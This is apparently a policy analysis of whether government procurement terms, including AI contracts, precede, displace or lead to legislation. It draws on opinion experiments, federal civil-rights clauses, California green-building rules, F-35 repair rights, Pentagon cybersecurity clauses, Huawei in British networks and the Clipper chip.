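No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI companies' commitments, or their contracts with the government, change support for AI laws. Surveys show what people prefer before they hear about any commitment. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22 percent, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24 percent. The institute favors stricter AI rules, but a study that asked the question differently reached a similar result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged policy packages whose features varied at random. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority whatever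 the AI was for, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

A preference for government rules does not protect a bill against a voluntary alternative. The activists in Malhotra's study also wanted government action before they read about the programs. The AI Policy Institute's own poll, *The AI Safety Majority*, reports a shift of similar size. In it, 57 percent of voters wanted to ban a local data center that no AI-specific rules would cover, but support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards. Because the safeguards were mandatory, the question tested the appeal of a milder rule, not of a company's promise.

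*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans, some of whom read about the environmental benefits of AI. Those people became less supportive of AI regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI.

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43 percent thought that AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, only 9 percent thought they do so mainly to protect the public, and a third were unsure. If people distrust the companies' promises in the same way, an AI company's voluntary limit may reassure fewer of them than a tuna company's did in the experiments. A contract might reassure more people because the government has signed it too, but the evidence is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital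 Minds* (2025) found that people who trust the government tend to support more regulation of AI, whereas *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no such relationship.

Real AI commitments also suggest why people might judge a program by participation. Anyone can check which companies signed the voluntary AI commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, but judging how much the companies did takes research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 separate judgments from public information. Very few voters or legislators will do that, and they can't do it for a secret AI contract.

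Private rules can also lead to public ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI systems, gives the example of airbags, which insurers supported and then lobbied the government to require. It also warns that effective private regulation may crowd out public regulation and keep the state from building its own expertise, but leaves that question to a separate paper.

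An experiment on AI contracts could adapt Malhotra's design fairly easily. It would need to vary how many suppliers had accepted a limit, whether the text was public, and whether the agency could cancel, then ask about both a law that copied the limit and a stricter law.

### Civil-rights clauses in federal contracts

Contract rules can last for decades, far longer than the few minutes an opinion experiment covers. The longest American record of such rules comes from civil rights. In June 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered agencies to put a clause in defense contracts forbidding discrimination against workers because of race, creed, color or national origin. Congress did not ban discrimination by private employers in general until the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

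The fair-employment clauses in defense contracts are unlikely to have caused the 23-year gap before the act by displacing legislation. Southern senators filibustered fair-employment bills in those years and would have done so whatever the contracts contained. The order of events also does not prove that the clauses led to the act. The clauses show at most that presidents could use purchasing to set a rule that Congress was unable to pass.

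The contract rules continued after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and required more than it did. Title VII of the act forbids discrimination by all but the smallest private firms. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which required contractors to take active steps to prevent it. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to compare its workforce with the qualified workers available locally. If it employed too few minority workers, it had to set goals and timetables and make a good-faith effort to meet them. These requirements applied to all the company's workplaces, including those that did no government work. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) cites a Department of Labor estimate that firms with sizable federal contracts employed about a quarter of the American workforce.

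Officials rarely used the harshest penalty, a ban on government business. By 2001 they had imposed it on 43 companies, although more than 500,000 had held federal contracts since 1972. About 60 percent of the banned companies later regained eligibility, typically after less than a year. In 2004 officials reviewed about 1 percent of the workplaces the rules covered.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Johnson's order with an order of his own, but Title VII, a statute, stayed in force. Almost sixty years of use had not made the contract rule any harder to remove, so limits in AI contracts may not become permanent through long use either.

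Contract rules may keep affecting companies after the rules no longer apply. Miller, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied workplaces when the rules began and stopped applying to them. Larger private employers report their contractor status and the racial makeup of their workplaces to the government every year, and Miller used the reports from 1978 to 2004. His main sample was 36,030 workplaces whose companies became federal contractors and later stopped, which he compared with 161,703 workplaces that were never under contract.

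Miller tracked each workplace before and after the year its contractor status changed, a method called an event study. Simply comparing contractors with other employers could mislead, because a company that already planned to hire more Black workers might find the rules easy to comply with and seek contracts for that reason. In the years before a first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend as at workplaces that never had one. It then rose by about 0.18 percentage points a year, from roughly 13.5 percent, and was almost 0.9 points higher after five years.

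The share kept rising after the contracts ended, but its growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year to 0.17. It rose a further 0.8 points over the next five years. Miller still found the effect more than a decade after companies stopped being contractors.

Miller found little evidence that these companies kept going because they hoped for another contract. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as workplaces that had never had one, and those that did win one showed no more persistence than the rest. He suggests that the rules had led companies to invest in better ways of choosing staff, such as job tests, trained personnel specialists and links with schools and employment agencies, which they had reason to keep using once they had paid for them. He cannot rule out other causes, such as managers changing their minds about Black applicants.

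Earlier researchers had mostly found smaller effects than Miller did, or none after the early 1980s. Miller argues that they underestimated the rules' effects because they compared current contractors with a group that included former contractors, whose workforces were still changing. Former contractors were common, since only about 35 percent of workplaces were still under contract a year after their first one. A researcher who compares AI developers with and without government contracts would make the same mistake by treating a developer that has lost its contract as if it had never had one.

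Whether an AI supplier keeps a practice after a contract ends probably depends on what it had to build. A developer that hired a testing team or created audit logs for an agency may keep them, since it has already paid to set them up. Dropping a ban on a particular use can be as simple as editing a usage policy or switching off a classifier. Permissive contracts could also have lasting effects, since a company that has trained a version of its model to accept military requests still has that version when the contract ends.

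Miller's evidence is of limited use here because the civil-rights rules were public, applied to every contractor above a certain size and had an office to enforce them, while agencies negotiate many AI terms one supplier at a time. He also measured how employers behaved, so his results cannot show whether habits learned under contract make Congress more willing to pass a law or give it less reason to do so.

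### Green-building rules in California cities

A purchasing rule may also influence companies that never sell to the government. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) looks for this effect in construction. During the 2000s, some California cities began requiring new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually the US Green Building Council's LEED rating. The rule did not apply to private developers, but Simcoe and Toffel counted how many of them in those cities registered projects for LEED anyway.

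Simcoe and Toffel's data cover 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green rules may have residents who care more about the environment, so private builders there might have chosen LEED even without the rules. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared the adopters with cities of similar size, demographics and environmental preferences. They measured those preferences partly by votes on ballot initiatives and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. They excluded seven cities that had also imposed green rules on private builders, and the four largest cities, which they could not match. That left about 30 adopters, or 4 percent of the sample.

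LEED spread faster among private developers in the adopting cities than in the matched ones, and more local architects, contractors and other building professionals passed the LEED accreditation exam. Cities that bordered an adopter but had no such rule themselves also saw more private registrations and more accredited professionals than their own matched cities. The average city had fewer than two private registrations over the eight years and 7.5 accredited professionals by 2008, so a few projects could account for much of the difference between cities.

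Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were reluctant to build to LEED without experienced suppliers, and suppliers were reluctant to train without customers. A city that guaranteed some demand gave both sides a reason to start. This explanation requires that trained professionals lead to more private projects and that projects lead to more training. To test the first link, they used green rules in distant cities, which they expected to change the number of professionals in a city without otherwise affecting its developers. For the second, they used the amount of new construction. They found a positive effect in both directions. If the rules had worked mainly by raising awareness, their effect should have been larger in greener cities, and it was not.

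An agency that published a testing standard for AI could start the same process. Specialists would learn to run the tests, and a hospital or bank could then hire them and ask its own suppliers for the results. This works only if the standard is public, because other buyers can't copy a term in a confidential agreement.

Simcoe and Toffel advise caution in applying their findings to other markets. Government is an unusually large customer in construction, where it accounts for 26 percent of spending on maintenance and repair. Green buildings can also pay for themselves through higher rents or lower energy bills, and LEED was new when the rules appeared. AI testing standards are also new, but government is probably a much less important customer for AI than for construction, and a limit on surveillance doesn't save a private buyer money.

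A purchasing rule that sets a single threshold could also hold a market back, because suppliers that would have done better may do only slightly more than it requires. Simcoe and Toffel think this is especially likely when the standard comes from companies that want to avoid stricter regulation, and they suggest that governments should sometimes avoid adopting a particular private standard. An agency that relies on a supplier's own usage policy takes a similar risk. People may also decide that the public sector is already "doing enough", much as Malhotra's respondents did when a whole industry acted.

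Simcoe and Toffel's data end in 2008, partly because California began to regulate private construction more closely, including with a statewide green-building policy that took effect in August 2009. By then the cities' rules had helped create a supply of trained professionals, which may have made the statewide policy easier to adopt. Simcoe and Toffel did not test this. A study of whether procurement rules become law would need to treat regulation as the outcome.

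## Defense cases: repair rights and cybersecurity clauses

Two long-running disputes over defense contracts show how Congress treats questions that the Pentagon and its suppliers have already settled by contract. One is about whether the military may repair the equipment it buys, and the other is about how contractors protect sensitive information on their own computers.

### What the military buys when it buys a weapon

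A weapon comes with technical data, such as drawings, repair manuals and test procedures. Data rights are the government's license to use, copy and share that data. *Who Controls the Wrench*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the Pentagon and the manufacturer negotiate these rights in the purchase contract. For years, purchasing rules encouraged the Pentagon to rely on manufacturers for long-term support, so manufacturers often ended up controlling the data needed for repairs.

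The license normally depends on who paid to develop the item, and the parties can apply this test to each part separately. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* notes that the Pentagon's handbook calls the result "Swiss cheese".

| Who paid for development | Usual license | What the government may do with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Unlimited rights | Use it and share it with anyone for any purpose |
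| Both | Government purpose rights | Use it and give it to other companies for government work, but not for their commercial use |
| Company | Limited rights | Use it internally, with narrow exceptions such as sharing it for emergency repairs |

Federal law gives the government unlimited rights in data needed for operation and maintenance, even if the company paid for development, but it excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data." A company and a military depot can easily disagree about whether a repair procedure falls under that exclusion. A license is also useless without the documents, which the company has to hand over only if the contract orders them. An official trying to keep down the price of a new aircraft can leave them out of the contract. By the time mechanics need them, the aircraft is in service and only one company can sell them.

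### The F-35

Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the Pentagon can obtain Lockheed-owned data for which the government has government purpose rights, but the company has a large stake in the rest. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, told his staff to make sure the government owned the data on future programs.

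Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, have criticized the arrangement for years. When the military had just over 250 F-35s, GAO found that military depots were six years behind schedule in developing the ability to repair the jet's parts and that the Pentagon had not defined what technical data it needed, Airforce Technology reported.

For a 2023 audit, GAO surveyed all 15 F-35 installations and visited two depots. GAO found that only about 55 percent of the fleet could perform its missions that March, far below the program's goals, and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. The Pentagon expected to spend about $1.3 trillion on operating and maintaining the aircraft over their lifetime. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials at one depot said the manuals they received were rarely detailed enough for them to repair a part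 or even learn how.

The auditors attributed these figures to shortages of spare parts, equipment and training as well as to missing data, and more complete manuals would not have fixed those shortages. But poor data makes the shortages worse, since a depot that cannot repair a part has to send it back to the manufacturer or buy a new one.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide which maintenance the government should do itself and what data it would need. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the F-35 program office had not consistently held Lockheed accountable for poor maintenance performance, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*. The following summer, the House Armed Services Committee was still asking for a list of critical F-35 data rights and an estimate of their cost, Defense Daily reported. The government had left those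 rights out of the contract a quarter of a century earlier.

Other equipment has similar problems. In July 2026 the Marine Corps' second-highest officer told Congress that contractors' restrictions on repair data were causing "significant" problems (Roll Call, *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues*, 2026).

### Three attempts at a repair law

Reformers have used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) because Congress passes it every year. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others first tried to pass a repair mandate, Section 828, in the NDAA for fiscal 2025. Contractors objected to the mandate and to Warren's requests for their cost data and financial projections, which the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2024) described as information companies normally keep confidential. The mandate did not become law.

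In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to seek repair rights in its new and existing contracts. Reformers still pursued legislation, which suggests that contracts alone did not satisfy them. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, introduced a bill, and both chambers put repair provisions into their versions of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. The White House supported the idea.

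Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the compromise bill without a formal conference committee and released it on December 8, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The final text omitted most of the repair language. The Intercept's *Congress Quietly Kills Military "Right to Repair"* (2025) reported that negotiators dropped the provisions after defense industry meetings on Capitol Hill. Warren and Sheehy complained in *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA* (2025), a statement from Warren's office, that the only opponents were companies profiting from a broken system. Because negotiators removed the language in private, no member had to vote publicly against it.

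The sponsors revised their approach for fiscal 2027. Both chambers' new versions made government purpose rights the default in contracts, as Field (2026) explains in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. That would let the military give repair data to a competing company for government work. The two versions differed in several ways:

- The House version covered more data. It also expanded the military's options for reverse engineering and created a process for settling disputes over data the government had already paid for, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats.
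- The Senate version applied the default more narrowly and did not settle how it would flow down to subcontractors and commercial suppliers. It allowed outside companies to do repairs in wartime, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported, and the Senate Armed Services Committee emphasized that contractors would have to justify restrictions on data.

The House committee adopted the repair language with wide support from both parties. The full bill passed the committee 44 to 12 but passed the House by only 216 to 212. A vote to take up the Senate's bill failed, 50 to 46, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigned for the repair provisions.

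The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, 2026. Section 154 concerns GAO's recommendations on technical data for maintaining the F-35 and on incentive fees for its contractors. It applies only to the F-35, so it cannot by itself create a general right to repair. Entrenchment depends on whether the final act also makes government purpose rights the default across the department.

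### The argument over intellectual property

Contractors argue that a repair law would expose much more than repair manuals. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, warned that the fiscal 2026 provisions could cover manufacturing data, source code, algorithms and trade secrets. ITIF (2025) also pointed out that existing licenses allow military personnel to make repairs, so the bill would mainly help the government's other contractors.

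A company that develops a part with its own money may sell it cheaply and recover the cost through years of spares and repairs. One argument against repair rights is that if the government can give the drawings to a competitor, the company will charge more at the start, invest less or avoid defense work. The Lexington Institute, which has received money from defense contractors, adds that the Pentagon has no central place to store the data it would receive. Some services have bought the same rights twice because they did not know another service already owned them.

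Reformers answer that troops cannot wait for a manufacturer's technician during a war, and that taxpayers often paid to develop the equipment. POGO argued in its 2026 letter to the committees that repair rights would save money and improve security. *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson 2026, MLex) reports that some intellectual property scholars think the provisions would still protect patents and trade secrets.

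ITIF is right about existing licenses, but a license to repair a part does not help a depot whose manual does not explain how. The investment argument is strongest for parts that a company developed entirely with its own money, because a new default would take away something of value, and the government should expect to pay for it. Even so, paying at the time of purchase, when several companies are competing, is probably cheaper than paying a sole supplier twenty years later.

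The same argument could arise over AI. ITIF noted that the Senate's 2025 exemption covered only unmodified commercial products. A standard chatbot would probably count as unmodified, but a model retrained on military data might not. Its developer would then have the same reason as an aircraft manufacturer to oppose a law on access, and the agency would have the same difficulty maintaining the system without the developer.

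### The cybersecurity clause

Defense contractors hold much information that is sensitive but not classified, such as drawings and test results. Clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's addition to the general purchasing rules, governs how they protect it. The Pentagon proposed a version in June 2011 and put it into force in November 2013. Unlike a negotiated AI agreement, the clause was a public regulation that went through a comment period and reached companies through the standard text of their contracts.

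The Pentagon broadened the clause in August 2015. Contractors had to follow a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST SP 800-171, which came to contain 110 security requirements, including multifactor authentication. They also had to report a cyberattack within 72 hours and include the clause in their contracts with subcontractors who handled the same information. After companies complained that they could not comply so quickly, the department issued a class deviation giving them more time to adopt multifactor authentication, then gave them until the end of 2017 to meet the whole standard.

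A company attested to its compliance by signing the contract, and nobody inspected its systems before the award. It could count as compliant while still lacking some of the protections if it wrote a plan for adding them, and the plan had no fixed deadline.

Results under the cybersecurity clauses were poor. In early 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network, according to the Washington Post. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined did not consistently use the required protections, even basic ones such as strong passwords. Contracting offices had no process for checking.

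Self-reported scores could be unreliable too. From late 2020 the Pentagon required companies to grade themselves against the standard, on a scale from 110 down to minus 203. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104. An outside consultant later scored it at minus 142, and the company did not correct its score for almost a year. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims, according to the Justice Department. One settlement doesn't show how common such errors were, but it does show that a signed statement could be far from the truth without the buyer noticing.

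### From signatures to certificates

In 2019 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check contractors before they could win work. It published the first version, with five levels of security, in January 2020. Companies objected to the cost and complexity, and the rule that began to implement it drew more than 850 comments. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let more companies keep assessing themselves.

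Under the final program, companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Most companies that hold more sensitive information need an outside assessment against all 110 every three years. For the most sensitive programs, government assessors check additional protections. The department estimated that a small company would pay a little over $100,000 for each outside assessment cycle. It began putting CMMC into contracts on November 10, 2025, which gave it a routine way to check compliance twelve years after the first clause. The general requirement for outside certification was scheduled for a year later.

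Congress and the Pentagon took turns over this period, but on each of the main questions the department proposed something before Congress legislated.

| Question | Pentagon's first step | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Must contractors report attacks? | Proposed a reporting rule in June 2011 | Required reports from contractors with security clearances in January 2013, before the clause took effect, and extended reporting to other critical contractors in December 2014 |
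| Which protections must they have? | Proposed them in June 2011 and adopted the NIST standard in August 2015 | Left the choice to the department |
| Who checks? | Announced CMMC in 2019 | Ordered a security framework for contractors in December 2019, with third-party certification among the elements to consider |

Section 1648 of the fiscal 2020 defense act, enacted in 2019, gave the Pentagon about six weeks, until February 1, 2020, to produce a cybersecurity framework. That deadline makes sense only because officials had already drafted one. Congress therefore gave a legal basis to a program it had not designed.

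### Entrenchment, codification and the part lobbying played

Congress has only partly codified the cybersecurity rules. It wrote the duty to report attacks into statute and endorsed the idea of a framework, but the 110 requirements and the certification levels remain in regulations and contracts that the Pentagon can revise. When NIST replaced the second revision of SP 800-171 with a third in May 2024, the Pentagon issued a class deviation keeping contractors on the second because companies and assessors had prepared for it. That preparation made the requirements harder to update, but no law has given way to these rules, so this does not amount to entrenchment.

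The repair case comes closer to entrenchment. The F-35's missing data was at first only a case of vendor lock-in. It became a legislative matter when companies with valuable repair businesses persuaded negotiators to drop a provision that both chambers had adopted. But the failures of these contracts also caused a backlash, which is why legislators wrote repair bills in the first place. If the fiscal 2027 act makes government purpose rights the default, that backlash will have succeeded after a long delay.

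Lobbying alone could explain much of the 2025 defeat. The provision had the support of both chambers, the White House and senior military leaders, but it was dropped in closed talks after industry meetings. The timing does not prove that the meetings caused this, but few other explanations are available. Some of the opposition also had nothing to do with weapons contracts, and would have existed even if the Pentagon had bought every drawing of the F-35. In *Right to Repair Provisions in NDAA Remain a Threat to Equipment Dealers* (2025), Associated Equipment Distributors, whose members sell and service construction and farm machinery, claimed part of the credit for the earlier defeat. Fisher, its head of government affairs, feared that a military rule would lead to similar mandates for the equipment its members sell.

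Old contracts still contributed to the defeat, because they gave manufacturers the repair revenue that made lobbying worthwhile. Congress also contributed, because its own statutes tied data rights to who paid for development. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much each contributed, so the label "entrenchment" should be tentative.

Lobbying explains less of the cybersecurity case. Contractors' complaints probably led to the extra time, the reduction in levels and the return of self-assessment for some companies. But the rules still became stricter over the decade, even though most contractors would have preferred to certify their own compliance rather than pay $100,000 for an inspection.

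The difference may lie in who could change the terms. The Pentagon could tighten its cybersecurity clause through its own regulations, and companies could only delay it. On data rights, federal law generally bars the department from requiring companies to give up rights in privately developed technology to win a contract, so reformers needed a new statute, which opponents only had to block.

A bill to limit military AI would probably lack the Pentagon support that the repair bills had, because the department already gets the AI terms it wants by contract.

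## Telecom cases: Huawei in Britain and the Clipper chip

The Pentagon signed the contracts that later limited its repair options, but the British government was not a party to the contract that brought Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, into the country's main telephone network. BT, the former state telephone company, signed that contract in December 2005, almost sixteen years before Parliament passed a law on suppliers that threaten national security. In the meantime, officials relied on advice, voluntary testing and a private agreement with Huawei. In the 1990s, the US government used its own purchases to try to control how Americans encrypted their phone calls, but that effort failed within about three years.

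### BT's contract and the ministers who did not know

In 2003 BT invited bids to supply equipment for a £10 billion upgrade of its network. When BT learned that Huawei was interested, it told officials, although no general rule required it to. Most of what the public knows about the next three years comes from *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of senior parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies.

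Officials from several departments considered whether the government could order BT not to buy from Huawei. They first told the committee that no such power had existed. The Cabinet Office later acknowledged that the Telecommunications Act 1984 would have allowed an order, and that officials knew this at the time. They had decided against an order because it could have harmed trade and diplomatic relations. The act would also have made the government liable for BT's losses, perhaps hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2004 a senior security official offered BT technical help but wrote that it would "have to take its own commercial decision".

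Nobody told a minister about the security concerns before BT awarded Huawei the contract in December 2005. That March, a government security center had advised telecom companies not to use equipment from untrusted suppliers. Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary, discussed the contract with BT in 2005, but only its effect on competition and British businesses. The home secretary first heard of the concerns in January 2006, when officials needed approval to help BT monitor Huawei's work.

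Huawei has always denied acting for the Chinese state. The fear was that its position might make an attack possible. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee warned that an attack through Huawei equipment "would be very difficult to detect or prevent".

Parliament took no action in 2005 because the people who could have proposed a bill did not know there was a problem, not because a contract had reassured legislators. The Intelligence and Security Committee said that if officials had consulted ministers, the ministers could have decided whether to ask Parliament for better powers. The existing law also contributed, because using it would have cost the government money, while treating the contract as BT's business cost nothing at first. Members of Congress who cannot read the Pentagon's AI agreements are in a somewhat similar position, although they at least know the agreements exist.

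### A testing center that Huawei paid for

BT began installing Huawei's equipment in January 2007. It set up its own security teams to work with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its contract with Huawei gave it some assurance about the products. When other phone companies bought from Huawei, the government wanted similar protection for them. In 2010 it persuaded Huawei to open a center in Britain that would examine its hardware and software, especially updates, before operators used them. A written agreement between Huawei and the government supported the arrangement.

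Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, all of whom had British security clearance. GCHQ defended this to the committee, arguing that as employees the inspectors could use Huawei's internal database of defects, which outside contractors almost never see, and had more influence over the company's engineers. The center's director, a former GCHQ deputy director, controlled its budget and hiring. The committee still called the arrangement self-policing and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

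The center also had little power over the operators or Huawei. Only three of the five operators that used Huawei equipment used the center. GCHQ called the contractual part of its strategy "the most fragile part". Huawei did not release all the code that the inspectors needed until March 2012, more than six years after BT signed its contract.

The UK government reviewed the arrangement in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government left the center's staff on Huawei's payroll but gave GCHQ a larger part in senior appointments and created a board to oversee the center. The inspectors did find serious flaws in Huawei's engineering. In its report for 2017–18, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could give "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control.

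The informal system may still have worked in the network core, which routes calls and checks who users are. Officials had long advised operators to keep Huawei out of it. By 2020 Huawei had about 15 percent of the core market in Britain, against roughly 25 percent of the mobile core market worldwide, according to DCMS's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020), the digital ministry's assessment of the planned law. DCMS thought the advice might explain the difference, but that operators might simply have preferred other suppliers. Operators could lawfully ignore the advice, which was one of the ministry's main reasons for wanting a statute.

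### How installed equipment narrowed the choices

Huawei was much stronger in the access network, which connects homes and phones to the core. It had about 35 percent of the market for 4G radio equipment and 45 percent for full-fiber broadband.

These shares also affected the next generation of technology. Britain's first 5G networks ran on top of existing 4G equipment, and one maker's 4G equipment would not work with another's 5G equipment. An operator with Huawei 4G masts therefore had to either buy Huawei again or remove working 4G equipment before installing 5G from another maker. Parliament had never debated whether Huawei should build the 5G network, but years of separate purchases had already made it the cheapest choice for several operators.

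In January 2020 ministers decided to exclude Huawei from the core and limit it to 35 percent of the access network. Many legislators wanted stricter limits. In March, 38 Conservatives supported an amendment that would have excluded high-risk suppliers entirely by the end of 2022, and the government defeated it by only 24 votes. In May, the United States cut Huawei off from products based on American chip technology. British security experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future equipment, and ministers announced a full 5G ban on July 14, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

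The table gives the estimates that the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, presented that day, as recorded in the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020).

| Decision | Added cost | Added delay to 5G |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020: exclusion from the core, 35 percent limit elsewhere | Up to £1 billion | 1 year |
| July 2020: no new Huawei 5G equipment after December | Up to £500 million | 1 year |
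| July 2020: removal of all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027 | Hundreds of millions of pounds | Some further delay |
| Total | Up to £2 billion | 2 to 3 years |

The operators bore the costs, as the digital minister Warman (2020) confirmed in a written answer. BT had already estimated its costs at £500 million over five years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK comms industry counts the cost of Huawei tech ban*.

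The operators also influenced the deadline. Shortly before the announcement, technology executives from BT and Vodafone told a Commons committee that removal would take "at least five years, maybe seven". They warned that a three-year deadline could cause signal blackouts, according to Mobile News' *The Science Select Committee delivers last rites to Huawei*. Ministers gave them almost seven and a half years. DCMS had also examined a faster plan to remove Huawei from both 5G and full-fiber networks within about two years. It recommended the slower plan, which it estimated would cost £1.6 billion in present-value terms, compared with £2.1 billion for the faster one.

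Ministers were most lenient with broadband companies, advising them to stop buying Huawei equipment after a transition rather than ordering them to remove it all. The UK government explained that this recognized the "established presence" of full fiber, where it had managed Huawei since 2005. The part of the network where Huawei had been longest therefore kept the most Huawei equipment. This is close to entrenchment, because a later rule accommodated the results of an old contract.

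Ministers also feared that excluding Huawei quickly would leave broadband companies dependent on a single supplier. The American sanctions affected only future products, so in the government's view they created no new reason to remove older ones. Huawei's installed equipment mattered in both cases, but it was probably not the only reason for the leniency.

### Sixteen years from contract to statute

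The Telecommunications (Security) Act became law on November 17, 2021, according to its *Explanatory Notes* (2021). That was nearly sixteen years after BT awarded the contract and about eighteen years after it first told officials of Huawei's interest. Under the act, ministers can classify a supplier as a security risk and order operators to limit or stop using it. The part of the act titled *Designated vendor directions* allows these orders to cover equipment that operators bought before the act passed. The obstacles to removing Huawei's equipment were therefore the cost of replacing it, the shortage of other suppliers and the risk of cutting people off, rather than existing purchase contracts.

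By then ministers had already announced the ban and its timetable. Legislators could still argue about speed and money, but they could no longer keep Huawei out from the start. The act lets ministers set the dates and change them without a new statute.

In October 2022 ministers used the new powers to designate Huawei, a step loosely comparable to the Pentagon's later designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They sent binding orders to 35 operators. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) explains that they postponed two interim deadlines because a few operators would otherwise have risked outages. The deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the core network moved from January to December 2023. BT missed the new deadline, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024).

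The final deadline is the end of 2027, 22 years after the original contract. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has closed the board that oversaw the testing center, even though Huawei equipment remains in use.

The European Union is now having the same argument over cost. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*, reports an industry estimate of up to $46 billion for removing Chinese equipment, about three times the European Commission's figure. The estimate comes from the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, whose members would have to pay. Once equipment is in place, a legislature faces the problem that the companies that bought it know the most about the cost of replacing it and have a reason to estimate high.

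### The Clipper chip

With the Clipper chip, the US government used purchasing as its tool from the beginning, whereas in the BT case the British government let a private purchase go ahead and dealt with the consequences. In 1992 AT&T finished testing the TSD-3600, a small device that attached to an ordinary telephone and scrambled calls. It was cheap enough that the FBI feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) had developed a chip that encrypted calls but left the government a way to decrypt them, and the Clinton administration announced it in April 1993.

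The method was called key escrow. Escrow means leaving something with a third party until certain conditions are met. Encryption depends on a key, a secret number needed to unscramble the message. The government planned to keep a copy of every chip's key, split into two parts that were useless separately, with a different agency holding each part.

A wiretap would have worked as follows:

1. Two phones agreed on a new key for each call, called the session key.
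2. The chip locked the session key with its own permanent key and sent it along with the call, together with the chip's serial number.
3. Police with a court order recorded the call and read the serial number.
4. The two agencies handed over their parts of the permanent key, which police combined to unlock the session key and listen.

FBI director William Sessions explained the plan to the White House in a briefing (Sessions 1993). Clipper's key was 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits for the standard encryption in AT&T's device, so it offered stronger protection against everyone except the government. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper trying them all would face about 16 million times as many.

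Sessions wanted the government to buy 9,000 of the phone devices with the chip, at about $1,000 each. AT&T expected to have made 10,000 by April 1993, so the order would have taken most of the first production run. The money, about $9 million, would probably come from property that the Justice Department had seized. The department could move the funds without a vote in Congress if it notified the appropriations committees 15 days in advance.

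In February 1994 the government adopted the chip's design as a federal standard and named the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to hold the keys. Companies and private citizens did not have to use the standard. The administration hoped that federal demand would make Clipper cheap and common enough for others to choose it.

### The flaw and the industry's response

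NIST received about 320 public comments on its proposal for the Clipper chip, nearly all hostile. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who worked at AT&T's laboratories at the time, later set out the main objections in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Criminals had no reason to use encryption that the government had promised it could break. The NSA had designed the cipher in secret, so outsiders had to take its strength on trust. Companies would also have had to buy special hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum, while an encryption program could be copied for almost nothing.

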